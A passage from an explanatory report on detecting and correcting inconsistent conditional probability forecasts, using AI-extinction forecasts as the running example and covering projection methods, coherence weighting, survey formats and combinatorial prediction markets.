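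None of these studies is mainly about AI. One of Zhu and Griffiths' 24 pairs of events was about AI, covering whether generative AI would be a trillion-dollar market and whether AI-designed antibiotics would be available on prescription. Some of Paleka and colleagues' questions about 2028 concern AI policy, such as whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management. Across all the 2028 questions, GPT-4o failed 35% of the total-probability checks, even when it wrote out its reasoning first. Paleka and colleagues give no separate figure for the AI questions.

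Extinction forecasts also lie outside the range that Potash tested, because its true answers are all between 10% and 90%. If the average residuals carried over to an outcome with a 1% probability, GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers would typically differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, such as 1% and 1.08%. Haiku's would be more like 1% and 1.4%, or 1% and 2.2% if the residuals matched those on its worst items. These differences are small compared with the disagreements among human experts. But models may handle rare outcomes worse, and they have no records to reason from when forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction.

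People who ask a model about AI risk tend to reveal their own views, for example by saying they are worried or quoting someone else's estimate. Andrews and Sarkar found that similar remarks disrupted forecasts of a single day's share price, even though the model had 60 days of data to rely on. A model has much less evidence to keep its forecasts of extinction stable.

Researchers could easily test this directly by asking each leading model the four questions about extinction and a condition, such as a developer losing control of an AI system, in separate sessions and several wordings. They could then repeat the test with dozens of conditions. The answers for every condition should imply the same P(U), so large differences between the implied probabilities would reveal inconsistency even if the model refused to give an unconditional forecast.

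## Correcting inconsistent forecasts after they are collected

An analyst who can't ask for better forecasts usually replaces the inconsistent ones with the coherent set that changes the numbers least. Osherson and Vardi proposed this method in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006) and called it the coherent approximation principle. Mathematicians call it projection because it resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a surface.

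### Splitting the gap

Projection is simplest with joint probabilities, because the law of total probability then involves only addition. The invented extinction forecaster's answers imply a 6% chance that the condition holds and extinction occurs, and a 3.5% chance that the condition fails and extinction occurs. These add up to a 9.5% chance of extinction, but the forecaster's direct answer was 4%.

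If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the best solution splits the 5.5 points equally, moving each number by about 1.8 points.

| | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 5.8% |
| Extinction with the condition | 6% | 4.2% |
| Extinction without the condition | 3.5% | 1.7% |

The correction lowers the total squared error whatever happens:

| What happens | Total before | Total after |
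|---|---|---|
| Extinction with the condition | 1.8064 | 1.8054 |
| Extinction without the condition | 1.8564 | 1.8554 |
| No extinction | 0.0064 | 0.0054 |

The improvement is the squared gap divided by three, or 0.055² / 3 ≈ 0.001, in every row. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If we treat the three numbers as coordinates, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, the possible outcomes are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). All three lie on the plane where the last two coordinates add up to the first. The correction moves the forecast at right angles to that plane, so the forecast's squared distance from every point on the plane falls by the same amount.

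An improvement of 0.001 is tiny. Gaps between forecasts of rare outcomes are usually small in absolute terms, and squaring makes them smaller still. For the forecaster who put extinction at 0.1% when the other answers implied 0.44%, the same formula gives an improvement of 0.000004.

As with the coherent alternative in the first section, the correction is sure to lower the total penalty, but not the penalty on each forecast. If humanity survives, for example, the penalty on the extinction forecast rises from 0.0016 to 0.0034.

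The corrected figure also depends on which questions the survey included. Without the question about extinction in the absence of the condition, the only conflict would be that the 6% joint probability of extinction and the condition exceeds the 4% direct forecast of extinction. Projection would change both numbers to 5%, which would make extinction impossible unless the condition happens, and the forecaster never suggested that. If the survey had instead asked about ten conditions, with each pair of joint probabilities adding up to 9.5%, the corrected forecast of extinction would be 8.6%, because there would be twenty joint probabilities and only one direct answer.

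### The dominance theorem

De Finetti saw a weakness in his betting argument. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recount in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, a forecaster trying to outguess an opponent might quote prices that differ from their real probabilities. De Finetti's scoring argument avoids this problem because it involves no opponent.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended de Finetti's result from the Brier score to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is proper, someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.2425 for answering 65%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the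 expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

The theorem has two parts. An incoherent set of forecasts always has a coherent rival that scores strictly better in every outcome. A coherent set has no rival that scores at least as well in every outcome. The proof generalises the argument about the plane:

1. Write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, which marks a corner of a shape.
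2. Every coherent set of forecasts is a weighted average of the corners, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. The coherent sets therefore fill the shape and nothing else.
3. An incoherent set lies outside. The nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than the original point was.
4. For scoring rules other than Brier's, replace squared distance with a measure called a Bregman divergence, which differs from rule to rule. The argument in step 3 still works.

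In Hess and Levine's version of the result, the gain is always at least the distance between the original forecasts and the nearest coherent ones. A forecaster who is only slightly incoherent may therefore gain very little. A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), shows that the total penalty doesn't have to be a sum of separate penalties for each event.

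### Conditional forecasts scored only when the condition holds

The theorem also covers conditional forecasts that are scored only if their condition happens. Schervish and colleagues proved that, if the scoring rules are continuous and proper, then for any incoherent set of conditional and unconditional forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every outcome.

Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, proved a similar equivalence with a stricter definition of coherence. In their example, a forecaster gives two incompatible events chances of 90% and 70% on the same condition. Their definition rules this out, but Schervish and colleagues' definition allows it because the forecaster might give the condition no chance at all. The stricter definition seems better for a survey that asks what will happen if someone builds artificial general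 intelligence (AGI) but never asks how likely that is. Under the looser definition, a respondent could give extinction a 90% chance and a flourishing future a 70% chance and still count as coherent.

However, the nearest coherent set may no longer be the one that always scores better than the original forecasts. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) describe projection as unique and certain to improve accuracy when the constraints involve only addition and subtraction. That excludes the law of total probability, which multiplies P(C) by P(U|C). For the extinction forecaster's original four answers, the nearest coherent set is 29.4% for the condition, 19.0% and 2.6% for the conditional forecasts, and 7.4% for extinction. If the condition happens without extinction, this set has a total penalty of 0.539, worse than the original's 0.532. The distance measure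 gives full weight to changes in P(U|C), although that forecast will probably never be scored.

The next table compares this correction with three others. One is the winning set from the first section. Another uses joint probabilities but measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which suits the logarithmic scoring rule.

| Correction | Extinction | If the condition happens | If it does not | Relative risk |
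|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20% | 5% | 5.0 |
| Nearest joint probabilities, squared differences | 5.8% | 13.9% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| Nearest joint probabilities, Kullback–Leibler | 6.2% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| Nearest conditional forecasts, squared differences | 7.4% | 19.0% | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| Winning set from the first section | 6.7% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 2.6 |

The four corrections give different risks of extinction, and the forecaster's answers are not enough to determine which is right. The relative risk varies less, falling by about half in each case. Someone who used the original answers to decide which conditions to monitor would have overrated this one.

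For rare outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler version seems preferable because it changes small probabilities in proportion to their size, moving P(U) to roughly the geometric mean of the stated and implied figures. The answers of the forecaster at 0.1%, for example, put extinction without the condition at 0.14%. The Kullback–Leibler version would cut that to 0.07%. Squared differences would cut it to 0.03%, about a fifth of the original figure, which is a drastic change of opinion even though it involves only a tenth of a percentage point.

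### Tests on human forecasts

Predd and colleagues tested projection on five panels with 160 people in total, in the same paper that discussed the three judges who each skipped a question. Students at Rice University forecast share prices and economic indicators a few months ahead, basketball enthusiasts forecast events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local property and pollution. Each person judged 34 randomly chosen events, none of them conditional. Ten were basic events and 24 were combinations such as "p and q" or "p or not q".

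To correct a whole panel's forecasts, the method pools everyone's answers and finds the nearest coherent set, with one number for each event. If everyone answers the same questions coherently, the result is the plain average. When those answers are joint probabilities, the result therefore matches that of weighting conditional forecasts by P(C). The three judges' averages were 10% for q and 20% for "p and q", and the method gives 15% for each.

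The table shows average Brier scores.

| Panel | People | As stated | Each person corrected separately | Plain average | Panel corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
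| Property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person separately improved the scores by 0.021 to 0.061. The theorem guarantees an improvement, so only its size is informative. It is far larger than in the extinction example, where the score fell by 0.001 across three forecasts, or about 0.0003 each. But two of the panels started out worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by answering 50% to everything, and they were still worse than that after the correction.

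Averaging people's answers helped more than correcting each person's answers separately in every panel except the one on share prices. Correcting the panel's answers together then improved on the plain average by 0.041 for share prices, but by only 0.005 to 0.015 elsewhere. This is probably because the share-price questions drew on 30 basic events instead of ten, so each question had fewer answers to average. Projection can make up for this by using answers to related questions. Many AI surveys have the same problem because they spread a few experts over a long list of conditions.

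Predd and colleagues also used a measure that the theorem doesn't cover, the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Correcting each forecaster's forecasts separately raised this difference in all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for share prices. This is better evidence that correction removes real errors. Correcting the whole panel's forecasts together produced a smaller difference than correcting them separately in four of the five panels, perhaps because pooling makes forecasts less extreme.

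All these results pool forecasts of basic events with the more numerous forecasts of combinations of events. If people mostly misjudge combinations, as the Dublin students seemed to, much of the improvement may have come from correcting those forecasts. An unconditional forecast of extinction is more like a forecast of a basic event, so correction might improve it less.

Osherson and Vardi had already reported that, on the share-price panel, corrected individual forecasts were more accurate than uncorrected ones, and the corrected panel forecasts were more accurate than both. Their method took hours, because an exact solution may need a separate variable for every combination of basic events. Predd and colleagues cut this to about ten seconds by repeatedly correcting small groups of related events in turn, but the result may not be fully coherent. They grouped each combination with its own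 components, which would leave the extinction forecaster with 5% for extinction, 5% for extinction with the condition and 3.5% for extinction without it. Each group is coherent, but the last two figures add up to 8.5%, which is 3.5 points more than the forecast for extinction. An analyst with only four numbers to correct does not need such shortcuts.

A later article, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), presents the approach as a way to let experts choose which events to assess and reports accuracy competitive with that of other methods.

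*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson, 2011) describes the largest test, in which about 16,000 people gave nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, some of them conditional. Projection was significantly more accurate when it gave more weight to people who seemed more credible. Both versions used projection, so the result supports the weighting but doesn't show that projection itself improves accuracy. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of estimates suggests, because they all concerned the same election. A method that happened to favour people who expected Barack Obama to do well would have succeeded for a reason that might not apply to the next election.

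### Giving coherent people more weight

Weighting by coherence gives more weight to people whose answers fit together, on the assumption that they tend to know more. Unlike correction, it leaves each person's forecasts unchanged. It also doesn't require waiting for any outcome, unlike weighting by past accuracy, which makes it attractive for questions about 2100.

The usual measure of a person's incoherence is the distance between their stated and corrected forecasts, here written i. For the extinction forecaster's joint probabilities, it is √(3 × 1.83²), or about 3.2 percentage points. Collins and colleagues compare three ways to turn this distance into a weight, with a setting b for how strongly to favour coherent people:

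- Wang and colleagues' exponential weight is e^(−b × i).
- Karvetski and colleagues compare each person with the least coherent member of the group, whose weight is zero. The weight is (1 − i / largest i)^b.
- Fan and colleagues (2019) use only the order. The most coherent person gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Collins and colleagues added the option of raising these to the power b.

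If b is zero, everyone counts equally. Suppose three people have corrected forecasts of extinction of 1%, 5.8% and 20%, and had coherence gaps of 0, 5.5 and 20 points. The plain mean of their forecasts is 8.9%. The weighted means are:

| Method | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Compared with the least coherent | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Order only | 5.8% | 1.0% |

When b is 10, two of the methods give almost all the weight to the most coherent person, so the choice of formula can matter more than whether to weight at all.

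Karvetski and colleagues introduced their version in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked 58 psychology students about four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw the related statements far apart, and the other 28 saw them one after another.

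Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers along with experiments in which 2,858 people drew conclusions from statistical information, including conditional probabilities. They corrected everyone's forecasts by projection before applying any weights. An unweighted average of the corrected forecasts already benefits from the correction, so any further improvement from weighting must come from identifying better forecasters.

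Weighting improved accuracy in both kinds of task, but sometimes made it worse, especially when the weights strongly favoured the most coherent people. Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by the average absolute error, which isn't a proper score, so the dominance theorem doesn't apply to their results. For example, if someone gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, changing both to 50% leaves the total absolute error at 1.

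They suggest two reasons why weighting works. In the statistical tasks, getting the right answer requires combining probabilities correctly, which also makes the answers coherent. In the general-knowledge task, coherence is only a sign that someone may know the answer. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give him 100%, Aldrin 0%, and one or the other 100%, which is coherent. A student who is guessing might say 50%, 50% and 70%, which don't add up. But a student who is sure that it was Aldrin will also be coherent, despite being wrong.

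The second reason seems weak for forecasts of AI extinction, because no forecaster knows the answer the way people know about Armstrong. The first reason applies to combining P(C) with the conditional forecasts, but not to the harder problem of choosing those numbers.

### Coherence as a sign of skill

Early studies by George Wright and colleagues found no consistent relationship between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small and measured coherence and accuracy in different ways. The accuracy score counted errors in both directions, while the coherence score let excesses and shortfalls cancel out. More recent research has found a relationship, including in forecasts of the 2011 baseball championship. Superforecasters also do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar's study of share prices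 found a strong relationship among language models.

It is less clear that coherence is a lasting trait that carries over between subjects. Collins and colleagues compared weights based on a person's coherence on the question at hand with weights based on their coherence on other questions, and concluded that coherence on one task predicts accuracy on another only to a limited extent. A person's coherence about elections is therefore not a reliable basis for weighting their forecasts of extinction.

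Weighting by distance also favours forecasters who think extinction risk is low, because their small numbers usually leave less room for a large gap. The forecaster at 0.1%, whose other answers imply more than four times as much, has a distance of only 0.2 percentage points. The one at 4%, whose answers imply 2.4 times as much, has a distance of 3.2 points. The first is proportionally more inconsistent but would get more weight. The weighted average could therefore be lower than the plain average just because the sceptics gave small numbers. Measuring incoherence in log-odds would reduce this problem.

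Weighting forecasters by coherence would also favour people who think that a condition makes no difference, as many participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk. They can be coherent without effort by giving the same probability with and without the condition, so they would get more weight than someone who tried to work out how much the condition matters and made a small mistake.

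Weighting works less well when the questions make it trivial to be coherent. The prompts in the institute's survey software made the published forecasts more usable but removed some of the evidence about who had been coherent without help. A survey can keep that evidence by recording both the first and the revised answers.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Projection divides the gap among the answers regardless of which one caused it. Suppose the extinction forecaster's two joint probabilities were right and the direct answer should have been 9.5%. The correction would raise the direct answer only to 5.8% and push each of the two correct numbers 1.8 points away from the truth, although the three numbers would be closer to the truth as a set. If the direct answer of 4% was right instead, the correction would worsen the only forecast that most readers look at.

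An analyst who knows which questions people answer most reliably can improve the correction by giving those answers more weight, so that they change less. Hess and Levine's method allows for such weights. If a change to either joint probability counts four times as much as a change to the direct answer, the corrected forecast of extinction becomes 7.7% instead of 5.8%. But there is little evidence on how to choose the weights. The experiment with coloured shapes and Potash's tests of language models gave conflicting results, and ArbitrageForecaster's similar corrections had mixed effects on accuracy.

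The tests on people all used questions whose answers were already known or would be within months. Researchers could measure how much the corrections helped, and could have adjusted the method if they hadn't, but nobody can do that for extinction by 2100. The mathematical guarantee still applies, since it holds whatever happens, but it only ensures a slightly better total score. Whether the correction brings the extinction forecast itself closer to the truth depends on which answers people get wrong, and tests on basketball or share prices may be a poor guide to that.

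Projection also can't settle the main disagreement about AI risk, such as the one between superforecasters and experts in the Conditional Trees study. Any set of three answers from that study that satisfies both bounds is already coherent, so projection would leave it unchanged.

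## Question formats and markets that build in consistency

A survey can prevent inconsistent answers, rather than correct them afterwards, by asking for three of the four numbers and calculating the fourth, asking for the probability of every combination of condition and outcome, or showing forecasters what their answers imply as they type. Any conflict between a forecaster's views remains, but each format moves it into a different number.

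### Calculating the fourth number

The invented forecaster gave the condition a 30% chance, and extinction a 20% chance with the condition, a 5% chance without it and a 4% chance overall. Suppose a survey had left out one of these questions and calculated the answer from the other three:

| Question left out | Forecaster's own answer | Calculated answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 4% | 9.5% |
| P(U\|C) | 20% | 1.7% |
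| P(U\|not-C) | 5% | −2.9% |
| P(C) | 30% | −6.7% |

The two negative answers are impossible, so the survey would have to ask the forecaster to revise something. The 1.7% is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary forecast. It implies that a developer losing control of its AI would make extinction less likely, which is the opposite of what the forecaster thinks.

Arithmetically, P(U) is the safest forecast to leave out and calculate from the others. The law of total probability multiplies each conditional forecast by the probability of its branch, so a one-point error in either conditional forecast changes the calculated P(U) by less than a point. Calculating P(U|C) instead means dividing by P(C), so a one-point error in P(U) becomes an error of 3.3 points if the condition has a 30% chance, and 50 points if it has a 2% chance.

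But this choice also discards the forecaster's direct judgement of the outcome, and Potash's tests of language models suggest that this judgement may be the better one.

### Asking for the four combinations

A survey can instead ask for the probability of each combination and require the four to add up to 100%. The forecaster's first three answers correspond to these:

- 6% for the condition and extinction
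- 24% for the condition without extinction
- 3.5% for extinction without the condition
- 66.5% for neither

Extinction again comes to 9.5%, and a forecaster who insisted on 4% would have to lower the 6% and the 3.5%. The format also suits surveys of many people, because averaging their answers can't create a gap.

Its weakness is that people tend to overestimate unlikely combinations. Suppose the forecaster holds exactly the beliefs listed above but misreads 5% of imagined cases, as in Costello and Watts's noise model. The four answers would average 10.4%, 26.6%, 8.2% and 64.9%, which total 110%. Scaling them down to total 100% puts extinction at 16.9%. If the survey instead fills in the last box automatically, the whole excess comes out of "neither" and extinction rises to about 18.6%. A single direct question would get an average of 13.6% from the same forecaster, so a format can guarantee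 coherence and still make the forecast that matters less accurate.

### Showing the implied probability

With a running display, a forecaster who typed 30%, 20% and 5% would see a total of 9.5%. The forecaster could accept that total or lower it to 4% by cutting the conditional forecasts to 8.4% and 2.1%.

The error ends up in whichever number the forecaster minds changing least. That may be the number with the weakest reasons behind it, but it may also be the one in the last box on the form, or the only one they haven't already stated publicly.

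### Tests of splitting a question up

A good experiment would randomly assign people to separate questions or one of these formats, ask about events that resolve soon, and score both coherence and accuracy. Most of the evidence is less direct. The experiment with coloured shapes suggests that it is better to ask for conditional probabilities than for probabilities of combinations.

Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, compared a direct forecast of whether Greece would leave the European Union by 1 June 2012 with one calculated from a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events directly affect which others, with conditional probabilities attached. In this one, Greece could withdraw or be ejected, and ejection depended on how Germany and the other members voted. The researchers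 set the conditional probabilities themselves, including a 90% chance that the others would follow Germany. The network combined these with a prediction market's forecasts of withdrawal and of a German vote to eject Greece.

Greece stayed. From late March, when the extra questions opened, the market's direct forecast had a Brier score of 0.002455 and the network's had a score of 0.000032, equivalent to constantly forecasting a 5% and a 0.6% chance, respectively, that Greece would leave. Traders couldn't go below 1%, but the network still scored about 20 times better when Berea and colleagues applied the same limit to it.

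This is weak evidence for decomposition. It comes from a single question, and the market already gave the exit less than a 10% chance. Because Greece stayed, any method that produced lower numbers would have scored better than the market. If Greece had left, the network would have scored worse.

Berea and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Sticha, Buede and Rees as evidence that trained intelligence analysts can build such networks and find them useful, but this doesn't show that the analysts' forecasts improve.

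### One market for every question

A combinatorial prediction market applies the same idea to a crowd. Ordinary markets price each question separately, but a combinatorial market has one automated market maker that holds a probability for every combination of answers to the questions and calculates every price from that distribution. Conditional and unconditional prices are therefore always consistent, and a trade on one question updates the prices of the others.

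Most designs use the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Hanson (2007) set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Anyone may replace the market's current forecast with their own. In return they receive the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one, so they gain if they made the forecast better and lose if they made it worse. Under the logarithmic rule, which Paleka and colleagues' automated dealer also followed, the trader's gain in whichever combination comes true is

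b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where b is a setting that determines how much it costs to move prices.

Suppose the market starts from the forecaster's first three numbers, with b at 100 points. A trader thinks that extinction after a loss of control has a 10% chance, not 20%, and changes that one number. The market maker keeps P(C) at 30% and divides it again, into 30% × 10% and 30% × 90%:

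| Combination | Before | After | Trader's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and U | 6% | 3% | −69.3 |
| C, no U | 24% | 27% | +11.8 |
| U, no C | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Neither | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0 |

The probability of extinction immediately falls from 9.5% to 6.5%, without anyone trading on it. The probability that the condition happened, given extinction, falls from 63% to 46%. The probability of the condition is still 30% (3% with extinction and 27% without), and the trader neither wins nor loses if the condition fails.

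P(C) stays the same because of how the rule prices bets. We can think of the trade as a series of tiny trades, each a fair bet at the current prices. In each tiny trade, a combination's probability changes by its current probability times the trader's gain in it, divided by b. Since the bet is fair and pays nothing if the condition fails, the probability-weighted gains in the first two rows add up to zero. One row therefore gains exactly as much probability as the other loses.

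If the market maker used the Brier score instead, the same change to P(U|C) would also lower P(C) to about 28.4%, even though the trader had expressed no view about P(C). Hanson proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule avoids this. Under that rule, an expert on AI accidents can trade on the consequences of an accident without changing other people's forecasts of whether one will happen.

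The trade can still change the probabilities of other questions. Suppose the market also covers an AI law, whose probability is 40% if both the condition and extinction happen and 60% if only the condition does. By Hanson's theorem, the trade leaves both figures unchanged. But it makes the condition without extinction more likely, so the overall probability of the law rises by 0.6 percentage points.

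A joint market covering all the combinations costs the sponsor no more in payouts than separate markets on the individual questions. If traders eventually become certain of the truth, the sponsor's expected payout is b times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the starting forecast. In the example, the expected payout is about 90 points for the joint market and 92 for separate markets on C and U.

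### What traders stand to gain

If the trader's 10% is right, the expected profit is only 1.1 points, and the trader has to set aside 69.3 points to cover the possible loss. Combinatorial markets can reduce the amount set aside when a trader's possible losses can't happen together. If the trader also halved the 5% forecast for extinction if the condition isn't met, that bet could lose 69.3 points too. But only one of the two bets can count, so 69.3 points are enough to cover both. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe methods for finding these reductions automatically.

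Despite the savings, traders still gain little by correcting forecasts about unlikely conditions, as in ordinary markets that refund bets. Questions about extinction also bias traders, because someone who lowers P(U|C) loses points only if nobody is left to care about them, and gains points if the condition happens and humanity survives. Anyone trading purely for points would therefore keep pushing P(U|C) towards zero whatever they believed, and the market's forecasts would be perfectly consistent but far too low. The design is better suited to earlier events, such as AI incidents and laws, than to extinction.

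### DAGGRE and SciCast

Hanson, Laskey and others at George Mason University ran two public markets of this kind with money from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. DAGGRE, which covered world events, operated from October 2011 to May 2013 but had no combinatorial feature until October 2012. Laskey and colleagues report that more than 3,000 people made at least one forecast on DAGGRE, with around 100 questions open at a time. On an average day, about 20 users made about 80 forecasts. In his blog post *See Our Combo Markets*, Hanson contrasted DAGGRE's exact consistency with the often large inconsistencies between questions on other markets.

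SciCast opened in November 2013 and covered science and technology. IARPA planned for about 10,000 experts to make conditional forecasts on about 1,000 events a year, according to its programme summary, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, reported over 10,000 users and about 800 questions, close to both planned figures. But the platform received only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. Small payments for activity caused large bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

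The main accuracy figure comes from the university's announcement, *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014), which reports that the SciCast method did 40% better than a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. SciCast was only a few months old when the announcement came out, so the test must have been DAGGRE's, and DAGGRE had no links between questions for most of those two years. It had already beaten an average substantially in its first year, according to Berea and colleagues. The 40% figure therefore supports markets over averages but provides little evidence about whether linking the questions helped.

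The choice of forecasters may matter more than the choice of method. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that elite forecasters' advantage over a crowd three times as large was substantially greater than the difference between markets and polls.

*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) is a more direct laboratory comparison of simple markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, and the combined reports of individuals working alone. In the larger version, an experimenter gave six people information about eight related yes-or-no variables, which have 256 possible combinations. Hanson writes in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments have confirmed the feasibility and accuracy of combinatorial markets. However, he invented the method, and such a small, controlled experiment is very different from public debate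 about AI.

### Microsoft's election market

A market that Microsoft researchers ran before the 2012 US elections gives a better idea of whether ordinary users want to bet on combinations. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues report that over a third of the 437 traders made at least one combinatorial bet, such as that the Democrats would win both Ohio and Virginia. The interface probably helped, since users built each bet from menus and saw it displayed as a plain sentence.

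The market's conditional forecasts were also consistent with one another. On 4 October, the market gave Mitt Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency, rising to 41% if he won Ohio, 32% if he won Florida and 31% if he won Virginia. Dudík and colleagues also published Barack Obama's chances of winning the presidency if he carried each state, and his chances of carrying one, two or all three of them. Together with the Florida and Virginia figures, these chances of carrying one, two or all three states imply that Romney had about a 24% chance of winning Ohio. The law of total probability then requires Obama to have had about a 90% chance of winning the presidency if he won Ohio, and the published figure was "over 90%".

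For most of the campaign, the market forecast the presidential race in each state more accurately than PredictWise, which combined polls, betting markets and a statistical model. The market was slightly less accurate on Senate races. Its advantage was larger for pairs of states, but the comparison there was with PredictWise's single-state forecasts, combined by crude rules such as treating states as independent. All the results come from one election, in which the state outcomes were closely related.

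### Computing limits and adoption

The number of possible combinations of answers doubles with every yes-or-no question. DAGGRE's 100 or so questions would have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to store. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that exact pricing under the logarithmic rule is #P-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of questions grows. Traders can exploit the errors in approximate prices, and *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) warns that the market maker's losses could be large or even infinite.

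Bayesian networks make the problem manageable when most questions bear directly on only a few others. The market maker then stores a small table for each cluster of related questions, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) puts that size at about five questions for DAGGRE, which requires a table of only 32 entries if all are yes-or-no. A cluster of 50 such questions would need about 10¹⁵ entries. However, DAGGRE accepted conditional trades only between questions in the same cluster. SciCast let users add links between questions, but required a minimum bet to offset the extra computing.

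Microsoft's market let users bet on millions of combinations by giving up perfect consistency. It quickly priced each group of related bets, then searched for contradictions between groups and made its own trades to remove them. Some opportunities for arbitrage could remain.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold works like this, which is why contradictory AI forecasts could persist on both sites in 2025 and 2026. Computing power is probably no longer the main obstacle, since Laskey and colleagues' method handled more than 10,000 questions in simulations. In his post *We Can Do Low Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson expected that once the technology was ready, the remaining task would be to make such markets legal.

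Commercial platforms also have little incentive to offer these formats. *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists questions worth asking about the consequences of seizing Venezuela's president, several of them conditional or slow to resolve. It says the difficulties have potential solutions, but the money is in sports betting. Another reason may be a shortage of forecasts, since SciCast's experience suggests that even 10,000 users may not make enough to keep hundreds of linked questions up to date.

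### Whether a forced fit hides confusion

An obvious objection to all these designs is that they make the published numbers agree without making anyone think more clearly. The invented forecaster shows how this could happen in a combinatorial market that starts at 30%, 20%, 5% and therefore 9.5%. Believing that 9.5% is too high, the forecaster lowers P(U) to 4%. The market maker adjusts everything else to match:

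| | Before | After the change to P(U) |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 30% | 28% |
| P(U\|C) | 20% | 9% |
| P(U\|not-C) | 5% | 2% |
| P(U) | 9.5% | 4% |

The forecaster then sees that the other three numbers are wrong and restores them one by one, which returns P(U) to 9.5%. The forecaster's net gain over the full round of edits is zero, because gains and losses under the logarithmic rule depend only on where the forecast starts and ends. The market stays coherent throughout, but its forecast of extinction depends on which question the forecaster answered last.

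Such a market can hide problems like the one Berea and colleagues found in their work on Greece. When they repeated the exercise with a deadline of April 2013, the network's forecasts were more cautious than the market's direct ones. They offered three possible reasons: the model was flawed, traders had neglected the supporting questions, or traders' own beliefs were incoherent. They could see that something was wrong only because the two forecasts came from separate sources, whereas a market that derived one from the other would have displayed a single number.

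The objection is less convincing when a format shows people the conflict and lets them respond. For example, working through the 16 scenarios may have led two superforecasters to raise their forecasts of extinction. A combinatorial market also keeps a record of trades, which would make it easy to spot a forecaster who kept returning to earlier positions.

A coherent price may also reflect nobody's opinion, because the market maker has to quote a price for a combination before anyone has traded on it. For pairs of states, Microsoft set the starting price between the price for independent results and the price for the strongest possible link. If the condition had a 30% chance and extinction a 9.5% chance, that range would allow P(U|C) to start anywhere from 9.5% to 31.7%. All of these figures would be coherent, but none would reflect a forecaster's judgement. Of the 514 different bets that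 people bought in Microsoft's market, 261 had only one buyer, so a market with hundreds of AI questions would probably contain many conditional forecasts that nobody had considered. Publishing the number of trades behind each forecast would let readers identify them.

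## Reading a conditional AI forecast that may be inconsistent

A conditional forecast can make a policy look helpful even though the same person's other answers suggest that it is harmful. Suppose a forecaster answers four questions about a proposed AI law and a catastrophe caused by AI:

- P(C) = 30%, the probability that the law passes
- P(U|C) = 8%, the probability of catastrophe if it passes
- P(U|not-C) = 9%, the probability of catastrophe if it does not
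- P(U) = 10%, the probability of catastrophe with nothing assumed

The implied probability is (30% × 8%) + (70% × 9%) = 8.7%, so the coherence gap is −1.3 percentage points. This gap is larger in magnitude than the one-point reduction in risk that the law seems to produce.

### How the choice of repair changes the conclusion

The forecaster could close the gap in several ways:

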